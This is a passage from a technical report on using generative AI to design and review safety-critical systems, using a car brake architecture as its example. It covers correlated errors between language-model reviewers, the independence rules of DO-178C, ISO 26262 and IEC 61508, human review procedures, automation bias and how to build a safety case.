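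People also need to see what a specification permits. In *AI-Based Engineering*, Rakow proposes that generative AI suggest scenarios and rules, formal methods check them for conflicts, and the people affected then review the consequences through simulated examples and targeted questions. The paper describes a vision and reports no results. For the brakes, a simulated example could show a driver pressing the pedal while the comparator disconnects both channels. An engineer would recognise the danger faster from this than from a formula.

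### Two proposals for AI in the checking process

*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes using AI for most of the software work that ISO 26262 requires. AI tools would design the architecture, write the code and test cases, and carry out reviews. Slotosch would classify every AI tool and check its output with conventional methods such as static analysis and code coverage. People would intervene at only a few points. He calls the concept mainly theoretical and says it lacks practical experience.

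Static analysis can find faults such as an uninitialised variable, and code coverage can reveal untested code, but neither establishes whether two brake channels should share a clock. Tests could exercise every line of both channels while the clock runs normally, without showing what happens when it fails. In this toolchain, the AI reviewer or one of the remaining human reviewers would have to find that flaw, so the architecture is a poor place to reduce human work.

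NVIDIA's proposal gives AI a smaller role. The presentation *Applying AI to safety-critical product development* (Di Miscio and Saracino, 2026) describes an AI reviewer for the software requirements of DriveOS, the company's operating system for vehicles. The reviewer checks whether each requirement breaks down properly into more detailed ones, and whether the requirements are correct, complete and consistent. It can flag problems but cannot edit requirements, and an engineer decides how to handle each flag.

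The argument for automating reviews is that they take so much work. Di Miscio and Saracino estimate that checking thousands of documents and other work products against each other would require tens of millions of pairwise comparisons and take people tens of thousands of working days. They tune their automated reviewer to miss as few defects as possible, even if engineers have to dismiss more false alarms.

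They list missed defects among the tool's risks, along with the danger that engineers become complacent when it flags nothing. They still expect the tool to fall into ISO 26262's lowest tool confidence level, partly because later work should catch the defects it misses. No known published figures show how often later work catches them. The tool's findings may support the case that the requirements are adequate, but must not be the only evidence.

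Di Miscio and Saracino want AI to review human work reliably before it generates work of its own. They also plan to extend the reviewer to other work products, which could include architectures. Their approach is easier to defend than Slotosch's because a wrong flag changes nothing until an engineer acts on it. But it saves less work, since people still write the requirements and judge every finding.

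### How often language models make the same mistake

If one language model proposes an architecture and another finds nothing wrong with it, the value of their agreement depends on how often both make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for two models that judge the same claims. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept it is

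p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Gorbett and colleagues use error rates of 10% and 5% as an example. They also tested 15 models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. With one method of doing so, the errors had a correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Applying those correlations to the example, and supposing that the claims are statements that a flawed design is safe, gives the following:

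| Relationship between the errors | Flawed designs that both models accept, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 50 |
| Correlation of 0.26, as between families | 220 |
| Correlation of 0.36, as within a family | 285 |
| The more accurate model's errors all shared | 500 |

Choosing a reviewer from another model family would reduce missed flaws by less than a quarter, leaving more than four times as many as if errors were independent. The benefit was even less clear in the experiment itself, where pairs from different families accepted 8.9% of false claims and pairs from the same family accepted 9.8%. Under a second method of reading the judgements, same-family pairs accepted fewer. A more accurate reviewer can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another company. The claims were simple statements, and Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more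 when one model judges another's output.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a second model may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

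Adding AI reviewers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions, which would almost never happen with independent errors. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. People also disagree about many of these questions, so some of the errors may reflect ambiguity. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models comparing the quality of answers were worth about 3.5 independent judges.

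No voting rule can correct an error that every model makes. Chen (2026), in *A Co-Failure Ceiling on Routing, Voting, and Mixture-of-Agents*, shows that if all models are wrong on a share β of questions, any method of choosing among their answers is right on at most 1 − β of them. For Kohli's panel, the limit would be 94.9%. A team cannot calculate β from the average correlation between pairs of models, so it has to count the cases in which every reviewer fails.

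### Shared errors in programs

Experiments in programming are closer to safety-related work. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-launch program. Different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, testing 48 versions, written in three programming languages, on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

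Many of these failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. An ambiguous passage in the specification caused further shared failures. Two brake channels written by different models could likewise share an error caused by the requirements or by a common but wrong method.

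Majority voting among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of all the failures came from a single poor version, which the others could outvote. At the 95th percentile, the number fell only from 429 to 419, so voting mostly removed an outlier and did little about the shared mistake. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that, on 224 programming problems, groups of five versions achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model less than 30%.

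### What a second AI review is worth

To test AI reviewers, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model (*When Does a Second Model Help?*). Two reviews by that model in new conversations found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. A smaller model from another company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

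The study is small, Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, and none of the material was an architecture. But even the better pair missed more than 40% of the planted errors, so review by two such models would not be enough to treat a design as fully checked.

An AI reviewer is most useful when it finds a problem. If it reports that both brake channels use the same clock, an engineer can confirm this from the circuit diagram, whether or not the reviewer is independent of the designer. If it finds nothing, the team learns much less. The team should not estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the error rates of the design model and the review model, because that assumes their errors are independent. The standards' formal requirements for independence also cover more than how often the two models make the same mistake.

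An AI reviewer's source material matters as well as the choice of model. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), an AI reviewer without an external specification checks code against itself rather than against what people intended. A reviewer of a brake system should therefore receive the hazard analysis, circuit diagrams and measured bus delays as well as the generated architecture and the designer's explanation. A contract checker adds a different kind of evidence because it cannot repeat a language model's reasoning error, but it can still use a wrong figure that the model supplied.

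A team can estimate how well its reviewers catch architectural faults by planting known faults in designs and counting how many every reviewer misses. If the designer's self-review and a second model both miss the same three of 100 planted faults, the combined miss rate is about 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could be above 7%. The estimate applies only to faults like the planted ones.

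## Human review and independence

No automatic check can decide whether the brake comparator should disconnect both channels, so people still have to review a generated design. Safety standards require some of this work to be independent, meaning that it is done by people who did not produce the work being checked. Depending on the industry and the integrity level, the checker may be a colleague on the same team or may have to come from another organisation.

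### How separate the checker must be

In aviation, a check is independent if someone other than the item's developer carries it out. The checker does not have to work for another company or report to a different manager, according to the summary of DO-248C, the official supporting text for DO-178C, in LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*. The aim is to keep a single misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. A tool can replace the human checker if its check is equivalent, but LDRA is referring to qualified tools, and a general language model is unlikely to qualify.

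According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, 33 objectives need independence at Level A, 21 at Level B, 8 at Level C and 5 at Level D. The FAA report by Holloway and Graydon lists the 13 that Level B adds to Level C's. They concern requirements, algorithms, code, data files and tests, but not the architecture. Level B does require an independent check that the low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, so a second person examines what each component does but need not assess whether the overall structure is sound.

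At Level A, three of the architecture objectives need an independent check, and tools leave much of the work to people. In *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2025), Ansys relies on peer review to check that the architecture is compatible with the requirements. Its software automates part of the consistency check, but people still review the interfaces to outside code and the protection against wrong inputs. Developers must use traditional methods for partitioning.

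ISO 26262 adds three confirmation measures to ordinary verification. As the conference organiser IQPC describes them, a confirmation review checks selected work products, and a functional safety audit examines whether the team follows the required processes. A functional safety assessment judges whether the product achieves functional safety. Part 2 of the standard grades independence:

- I1 requires a different person.
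- I2 requires someone from a different team, with a different direct superior.
- I3 requires someone from a department or organisation with separate management, resources and release authority.

Under ISO 26262, the assessment of an ASIL D brake controller requires independence level I3. In the standard's 2018 edition, confirmation reviews cover the dependent failure analysis but not the software architecture, which receives an ordinary verification review. An independent reviewer might therefore read an analysis that omits a shared clock without studying the architecture diagram it was based on.

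IEC 61508 sets the independence of the assessor by SIL, as Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* shows. In the table, "simpler" and "harder" cases stand for the standard's two alternative minimums:

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Minimum | Minimum in simpler cases | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | More than required | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum in simpler cases | Not enough |
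| Independent organisation | More than required | More than required | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum |

Complexity, novelty and a lack of experience with similar designs are reasons to require a more independent assessor. A company using its first generated architecture at SIL 3 should therefore expect to need an independent organisation. According to the automation supplier Omron, that organisation can be part of the same company if its management and resources are separate. A small company may have to look outside even for an independent person. The engineering company ABB notes that IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, is less strict and does not require a more independent assessor at higher SILs.

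A functional safety assessment cannot replace a detailed design review. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019) describes it as a judgement on whether the system is safe enough, including whether its requirements are complete and sufficient. The assessors recommend acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. Lundteigen writes in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* that in the process industries, one or two people typically prepare for a few days, then spend one or two days on interviews. They only spot-check the main documents, so they could easily miss a dangerous connection in a generated design that nobody else had reviewed closely.

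### Who produced a generated design

In the invented provenance record for the comparator, the architect M. Okafor accepted the model's design after changing two numbers. Okafor therefore can't verify the design independently, even though the model produced it and using Okafor would save the cost of another reviewer. If Okafor wrote the prompt and wrongly believed that the 50-millisecond limit applied only to detecting a fault, the prompt would contain that mistake, the model's design would reflect it, and Okafor would approve the result.

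Counting Okafor's signature as the independent check also leaves the design without a human author who has taken responsibility for its decisions. Bucaioni and colleagues treat "human responsibility" and "independent eyes" as separate principles of certification.

The manager would have a better case if another engineer had worked with the model and Okafor had seen only the finished design. Whether an engineer can verify the design therefore depends on what that engineer did. No known standard addresses this directly, so the table applies the purpose of the independence rule:

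| The engineer's part in the design | Suitable as the independent checker at Level A? |
|---|---|
| Wrote the prompt or selected the model's source material | No, because a misunderstanding could affect both the design and the check |
| Chose one of several generated designs | No, because the choice is a design decision |
| Edited the design or adopted its reasons | No |
| Watched the work without contributing | Doubtful |
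| First saw the design when it was ready for review | Yes |

It is doubtful that someone who watched the model generate the architecture can review it independently, because they have already read the model's explanations. The US Department of Energy's *Independent Verification* excludes anyone "involved in performing or observing" the work, which is a stricter rule than DO-178C's.

If the team tries to qualify the model as a tool at either of the two strictest tool qualification levels, the prompt's author should not write the cases for verifying it, because the prompt is effectively part of the tool. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024) explains that, at these levels, the people who write a tool's verification cases should not have developed the tool.

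Bucaioni and colleagues want people to oversee the model throughout the design work instead of only checking the result. This could catch errors earlier. But anyone who directs the model day by day becomes one of the designers, so the team would still need a separate reviewer.

### A review from start to finish

The following procedure combines common aviation practice with steps for AI-generated designs. Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* describes the baselines, problem reports and change control board.

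1. **Entry.** The architect places the design in a baseline, a fixed version that nobody can change without formal approval. The automatic checks have passed, and the decision and provenance records are complete.
2. **Reviewers.** A person chooses reviewers who understand the hazards and the hardware. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that one wrong link created by an AI agent could lead another agent to choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.
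3. **Material.** Reviewers receive the requirements, hazard analysis, circuit diagrams, timing measurements and architecture description. The moderator holds back the model's explanations.
4. **Expectations.** Before opening the design, each reviewer writes down which parts must be independent, what must happen after each fault and how long it may take.
5. **Reading.** Each reviewer compares the design with these expectations alone, then works through the questions below. The moderator then releases the explanations.
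6. **Findings.** For each problem, the reviewer records the affected item and version, the requirement or hazard concerned, and the evidence.
7. **Closure.** A change control board decides whether to correct, defer or reject each finding, and records why. Someone other than the architect confirms each correction, and the team repeats any analysis it affects.
8. **Sign-off.** Each reviewer signs for a stated version and a stated set of questions. Quality assurance staff confirm that the team followed the procedure and that no finding has disappeared.

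For the shared clock, a reviewer might write: "Both channels use one oscillator. No requirement supports the assumption that it keeps running. If it stops, the car loses its brakes." The team might then add a second oscillator. Editing the software diagram alone would not remove the fault, so the finding should stay open until someone has confirmed the change in the circuit diagram and repeated the dependent failure analysis.

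Ordinary review questions still apply. An assessment checklist from Lundteigen, for example, asks whether designers have arranged voting groups to minimise common-cause failures. A generated design adds further questions:

| Question | What it could reveal in the brake example |
|---|---|
| Which alternatives did the engineer consider, and why did they lose? | A discarded run gave each channel its own clock |
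| Which assumptions does no requirement support? | The clock never stops |
| Which parts and numbers came from the model alone? | The gateway, and the wait for three mismatches |
| Which information did the model not have? | The motor supplier's 25-millisecond reaction time |
| Which claims rest only on generated text? | A worst-case delay that no timing tool calculated |
| When could a component cause harm while working as designed? | The comparator disconnects both channels while the driver is braking |

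The architect should answer without asking the model for new reasons during the meeting. If the architect cannot defend a choice, that is a finding, even if the choice later proves sound.

In aviation, the certification authority usually conducts four reviews of its own, covering planning, development, verification and final certification. At the planning review, an applicant should explain how it will use the model and who it considers the producer. Rapita Systems warns that changing the verification process after that review means renegotiating with the authority.

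### How many faults people find

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) written by developers using the Personal Software Process, a disciplined development method. When developers reviewed no more than 200 lines of code per hour, design reviews found nearly two thirds of the defects present, and code reviews found more than half. The developers were reviewing their own small programs, so these rates may not apply to reviews of another engineer's brake architecture, but they suggest that even a careful review misses a substantial share of defects.

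The way reviewers read a document also affects how many faults they find. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Porter, Votta and Basili had 48 graduate students look for faults in requirements documents. Students who worked through specific fault scenarios found more than those using a general checklist, who did no better than students without a set method. Meetings produced no net gain, because groups found new faults but failed to record about as many that individuals had already noticed. Although the study covered requirements rather than architectures, its results support giving each reviewer particular failures to investigate and recording individual findings before the meeting.

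Reviewing AI output introduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated result and discount evidence against it. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, alone and with AI advice. The advice improved their overall performance, but they showed a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but appeared to make the consequences worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rates this as strong evidence but warns that the setting was pathology, not software review.

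The 7% figure may understate the problem. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, divides the number of such errors by all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the advice was right. If the 7% was calculated the same way and the advice was wrong in, for example, a quarter of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate in 28% of the cases with wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* also measures anchoring, which is the pull of a suggestion on a person's judgement. If B is the unaided estimate, P the AI's prediction and F the final estimate, the measure is

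|F − B| / (|F − P| + |F − B|)

A value of 0 means the person did not change their estimate, and 1 means they adopted the model's prediction. Suppose a reviewer estimates the brakes' worst-case response at 120 milliseconds, reads the model's figure of 90, and settles on 100. The measure is 20 / (10 + 20), or about 0.67. If the limit is 100 milliseconds, the reviewer's conclusion has changed from a clear violation to an apparent pass because of the model's suggestion.

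Accepting a suggestion is also often easier than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-labelled suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. A review form that lets reviewers accept a component with one click but requires a page of text for an objection would encourage the same behaviour.

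*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) classified 48.8% of the observed actions of 14 student and professional developers as biased. Interactions with a language model accounted for 56.4% of the biased actions. These figures are not error rates, because a biased action doesn't always cause a defect. No known published experiment has measured how many dangerous faults engineers find in a generated safety-related architecture, or compared that with how many they find in human designs.

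### Over-reliance and unwarranted rejection

Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, a paper for the engineering society SAE, consider two opposite errors: relying too much on a language model and rejecting it without good reason. They classify uses of language models in safety-critical engineering by impact, autonomy and the observability of what the model produces. Their German abstract calls this the IAO taxonomy. Impact concerns the possible consequences, autonomy how independently the model works, and observability, on a natural reading, how well people can inspect the output for errors. The following ratings for the brake project are illustrative:

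| Use | Impact | Autonomy | Observability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest three monitoring patterns to an engineer | Medium | Low | High, because the engineer can compare short descriptions |
| Propose a timetable for the processor | High | High | High, because a conventional program can check every deadline |
| Propose the whole architecture | High | High | Low, because a missing component leaves no trace |

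*Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026) describes a similar scheme, with four levels of autonomy, that considers only autonomy and impact. Under that scheme, the timetable and the whole architecture could receive the same rating, although the timetable is much easier to check. Adding observability therefore helps decide where reviewers should spend their time. It can also mislead, because a clear diagram is easy to inspect but doesn't show what is missing.

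Thomas and Wagner conclude that language models can offer substantial benefits in engineering but create significant development risk without safeguards. They also examine the cultural and psychological influences on trust. Too much trust and too little are both problems in a brake project. An engineer who relies too heavily on AI accepts the shared clock because the design looks professional, while one who distrusts every AI tool may dismiss a correct warning about that clock, particularly after a week of false alarms.

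The share of AI suggestions that engineers accept does not show whether they are accepting wrong ones or rejecting right ones. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites a study by Sabouri and colleagues in which developers kept only 52% of AI-generated suggestions. Suppose a model makes 20 suggestions, of which 10 are right. An engineer who accepts only the 10 right ones and one who accepts only the 10 wrong ones both have an acceptance rate of 50%. A team should therefore use cases where the answer is already known to record how many wrong suggestions its engineers accept and how many right ones they reject.

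### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose an architecture contains 20 serious defects and the first reviewer finds 60% of them. That reviewer finds 12 and leaves 8. A second reviewer with fresh eyes, who also finds 60% of whatever is there, removes 4.8 of the remaining 8 on average. But if the second reviewer has the same blind spots as the first and finds only 20% of the remainder, the result is much worse:

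| Second reviewer | Found by the second reviewer | Remaining from the original 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| Has fresh eyes | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Shares the first reviewer's blind spots | 1.6 | 6.4 |

If each additional reviewer also found 20% of what remained, four of them would do about as well as one with fresh eyes (8 × 0.8⁴ = 3.3). In practice, four people with the same blind spots would probably do worse, because the first would find the easiest remaining defects and leave the harder ones for the others.

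Shared blind spots also lead teams to underestimate how many defects remain. If two reviewers work independently, a team can estimate the total number of defects by multiplying the numbers each found and dividing by the number both found. Suppose an architecture has 20 serious defects and each reviewer finds 12. Independent reviewers would have 7.2 in common on average, which gives the correct estimate of 12 × 12 / 7.2 = 20. If shared blind spots raise the overlap to 10.4, the estimate falls to 12 × 12 / 10.4, or about 13.8. The reviewers have found 13.6 defects between them, so the team would conclude that almost none remain, when 6.4 do.

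Formally independent reviewers can still make the same mistake. For example, two engineers from different departments can read the same generated explanation and both come to believe that the system's clock never fails. To reduce this risk, one reviewer could start from the hazards and the other from the circuit diagrams, and each should record their findings before seeing the other's.

### Making reviews more reliable

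A team can give its reviewers smaller designs, but the reviewers may then miss interactions between the pieces. If the team divides 16 components into four groups of four, the reviewers examine only 24 of the 120 possible pairs, because the other 96 span two groups. The clock problem could be among those 96, with channel A in one review and channel B in another. Small reviews therefore work only if the team also reviews everything the groups share.

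Having reviewers write down their expectations first should reduce anchoring. The pathology results suggest that some anchoring will remain, since the experts who showed automation bias had made a correct estimate before the AI's advice changed their minds. A written expectation at least leaves evidence of the change. If a reviewer expected separate clocks and later accepted a shared one, the moderator can ask what new fact justified the decision.

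A team can also test human reviewers with planted defects, as it would AI reviewers. Telling the reviewers that their copy of the design contains planted defects gives them a reason to stay alert. But a small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of defects they find. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted defects, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 26% and 88%. The team must keep the altered copy separate from the real baseline.

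Limiting the pace of review addresses fatigue. Architecture review has no established equivalent of 200 lines per hour, so a team would have to set its own limit and adjust it from results. At three minutes per pair, the 120 pairs take six hours, or three days at two hours a day, before the reviewer has considered any groups of three. A model could generate dozens of architectures in those three days. The team should send only as many designs as its reviewers have time to review, since a longer queue creates pressure to approve designs unread.

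Training may also help. In *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, Zafar (2025) used STPA to study how engineers interact with language models and proposed validation practices and training to manage the risks. Zafar adds that these measures still need testing in real projects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly suggests helping users form accurate expectations of a system. The brake team's engineers could, for example, be shown convincing designs with a fatal flaw and correct AI warnings that an earlier team ignored.

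### Whether full review cancels the time saved

If people have to review everything, the model may save little time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* hypothesizes that verification is the largest burden in programming with AI, but notes that its supporting study did not quantify the effect. However, Padubrin, Kulzer and Guerocak (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Architecture for Systems Engineering Automation*, report that initial evaluations indicate significantly reduced engineering effort even with human oversight.

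An independent review is not an extra cost where the project would have reviewed a human design anyway. The additional work is the architect's effort to understand decisions that the model made, and the reviewers' extra questions. With invented figures, the comparison could look like this:

| Work | Human design | Generated design |
|---|---|---|
| Create the design | 10 days | 1 day |
| Study it, adopt the reasons and complete the records | Included above | 4 days |
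| Review it independently | 4 days | 5 days |
| Total | 14 days | 10 days |

The project saves four days overall, although the design work alone is nine days shorter. If reviewers reject the generated design and the team repeats the whole process, the total becomes 20 days. On average, the saving disappears once this happens to 40% of generated designs, assuming that human designs pass the first time and that a second generated design always passes. Human designs also fail reviews, so the real break-even point would be higher.

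The objection is therefore right about projects that expect to save nearly all the design time, but the model may still be useful. A team might gain more by using it to generate alternatives for comparison. However, a manager who saves that time by cutting the five-day review has removed the check that was supposed to make the generated design acceptable.

Reviewers may also become less able to do their job over time. Research summarised in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) shows that automation can improve performance while reducing people's involvement, which makes it harder for them to intervene when something goes wrong. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) raised a related concern about industrial operators losing skills they no longer practised. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* treats the application of these findings to code review as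 an analogy, not established evidence. A similar decline is plausible in architecture review, because engineers learn which structures fail partly by designing some themselves. Companies could have their reviewers design some systems without AI, and should count that practice as part of the cost of using the model.

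## The safety argument, approval and legal responsibility

By the end of the reviews, the brake team has timing analyses, test reports, circuit diagrams and signed findings. An assessor then has to judge whether this evidence shows that the brakes are safe, and the team explains why it does in a safety case. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on reviewing safety cases automatically, cites one for an air traffic control system that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents.

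### Claims, arguments and evidence

*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the brakes reach a safe condition within 50 milliseconds of a fault". Evidence is a record that supports a claim, such as the report of a fault-injection test. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Developers start with the claim that the system is acceptably safe, then split it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They must also explain why they split it that way.

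In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend a strict form of this method called Assurance 2.0. Each step should be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the wider one must be too. This usually requires an extra claim about the step itself. For example, "the channels share no clock, power supply, memory or software" shows that the channels are independent only if the list covers everything that could stop both.

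They also separate what engineers measured from what they want to conclude. The brake team may have stopped channel A's clock 100 times and seen channel B keep working each time. To conclude from this that no clock fault can stop both channels, the team has to explain why stopping a clock is an adequate test when a real clock can also run too fast.

A defeater is a recorded doubt about any part of the case. Before the case is finished, the team must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters can stay in the file, where an assessor with the same doubt can find the answer.

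### A safety argument for the corrected brakes

The team has corrected the architecture the model proposed. They removed the gateway and gave each channel its own clock oscillator and a separately developed signal filter. The comparator runs on its own core, samples every 5 milliseconds and reports a fault after four mismatches. It uses a simple third calculation of the braking force to identify which channel is wrong, and a hardware interlock prevents it from disconnecting both.

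The top claim is that this architecture is acceptably safe for one car model, under stated conditions of use and servicing. Five narrower claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it | What would answer the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design meets its requirements | Contract check (90 of 100 ms), fault-handling calculation (45 of 50 ms), links from hazards to tests | The bus figure ignores diagnostic messages, which would raise 90 ms to 105 | A reserved time slot for brake commands, and measurements on a fully loaded bus |
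| Its assumptions hold | Measurements in which noise bursts last less than 15 ms | The team measured a new car, and worn connectors may be noisier | Measurements with aged wiring, and counts of mismatches in cars on the road |
| The channels are sufficiently independent | Dependent failure analysis, circuit diagrams, build files, tests that stop one clock at a time | Both oscillators draw power from one voltage regulator | A second regulator, and a test that cuts the power to each channel |
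| Named people understand the decisions | Decision records, and the reviewers' expectations and findings | The architect can repeat the model's reasons but cannot apply them to a new fault | An interview in which the assessor asks about a fault that the records do not cover |
| The checks would catch errors introduced by the tool | Independent review, provenance records, results with planted faults | The planted faults were easier to find than the model's real errors | Planted faults copied from the model's earlier mistakes |

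A safety argument for a human design would often leave the fourth claim unstated. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), which is mainly about AI in aircraft, notes that conventional techniques assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. With a generated architecture, the team has to show that such a person exists.

The first claim takes the safety requirements as given, so a deductive argument also needs a sixth claim, that these requirements cover the hazards. The hazard analysis supports this claim, but one reason to doubt it is that the engineers may have considered unwanted braking more thoroughly than loss of braking.

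Doubts about separate claims also add up. Suppose the team is 95% confident in each of the six. Unless it assumes something about how the errors are related, it must allow for a chance of up to 6 × 5%, or 30%, that at least one claim is false, so it can defend only 70% confidence in the top claim. To defend 95%, it would need about 99.2% confidence in each claim. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this kind of worst-case calculation as one way to combine confidence.

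The claim of independence is probably the hardest to support. In the earlier calculation, the design met its target only if fewer than about 0.09% of failures had a shared cause. Separate clocks remove one such cause, but it would be hard to show that so few shared failures remain. The checklist in Part 6 of IEC 61508 gives no value below 0.5% for electronic logic. At 0.5%, the rate of losing both channels is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is five times the target.

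If better hardware reduced each channel's failure rate from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, the combined rate would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, half the target. An engineer comparing the old and new diagrams would see that the shared clock had been removed and might check nothing else. The need for better hardware becomes clear only when someone has to calculate the combined failure rate.

### How much a piece of evidence adds

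Assurance 2.0 also has engineers ask how much a piece of evidence should change their belief, and whether they would expect to see the same evidence if the claim were false. Suppose they start with a 10% chance that the channels share something dangerous. The other figures in this table are also invented:

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the design is sound | Chance of seeing it if the design is flawed | Remaining chance of a flaw |
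|---|---|---|---|
| The model states that the channels are independent | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |
| Engineers trace every supply and library and find nothing shared | 95% | 20% | 2.3% |
| Engineers cut each clock and supply in turn, and one channel always keeps working | 95% | 5% | 0.6% |

For the second row, the calculation is 0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95). The model's statement is almost worthless as evidence because the model would probably write it in either case. A safety case can include hundreds of pages of such statements without giving an assessor much more reason for confidence.

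### How an argument can go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby list three ways the assurance of AI might fail. Engineers might address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks they do address, or fail to communicate their claims to the people who rely on them. These warnings draw on experience with conventional critical systems, so they also apply to conventional brakes designed with AI.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements validation, and sometimes to earlier work such as hazard analysis. They cite the 737 MAX crashes, where the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. They do not list the accidents behind their broad statement about modern aircraft, but it suggests that the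 sixth claim in the brake argument deserves at least as much effort as the other five, even though that claim has little to do with who drew the architecture.

Weak techniques are especially dangerous where engineers rely on diversity. Bloomfield and Rushby expect a second, independently developed component to make a system safer, but warn that the improvement is very difficult to quantify. The brake team can therefore use its two different filters as a safety measure, but cannot multiply their failure probabilities in the safety case.

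Long after approval, engineers may change a system without knowing what its safety argument assumes. Suppose the brake argument assumes that the car tests each channel at the start of every trip, and a later update removes the test to shorten start-up time. The engineers who wrote the update may never have seen the safety case, which is several hundred pages long. Bloomfield and Rushby expect evaluators to write a short statement for users that explains why the system is safe and under which conditions.

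They regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards in assurance. They suggest a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion, as one safeguard. The brake team could ask an engineer who did not work on the design to try to prove that the corrected brakes are unsafe.

### Arguing from the product or also from the process

The team could leave the language model out of its safety argument, because two identical designs with identical evidence deserve the same verdict, whoever proposed them. The FAA's roadmap supports this view by making companies responsible for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". An argument about the product alone also avoids encouraging engineers to hide their use of AI. If assessors demanded much more evidence whenever a team mentioned AI, some engineers would stop mentioning it, and nobody can reliably tell from a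 finished diagram whether its author used it.

The FAA and NASA are exploring an alternative to the usual objectives that would suit such an argument. They call its three parts the Overarching Properties:

- Intent means that the defined behaviour is what people need from the system.
- Correctness means that the product has this behaviour.
- Innocuity means that anything in the product beyond what the definition requires has no unacceptable effect on safety.

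Innocuity is useful for generated architectures because it covers parts that the AI added without a requirement, such as the gateway. The team would have to show that each of these parts was harmless or remove it.

However, evidence about the product is always incomplete, and what it misses depends partly on how people made the design. If engineers trace the supplies as in the second row of the table, the remaining risk depends on the initial risk. A 1% chance of a dangerous shared resource falls to 0.2%, and a 30% chance falls to 8.3%. Nobody has published figures showing which starting point is closer to the truth for a given model and prompt.

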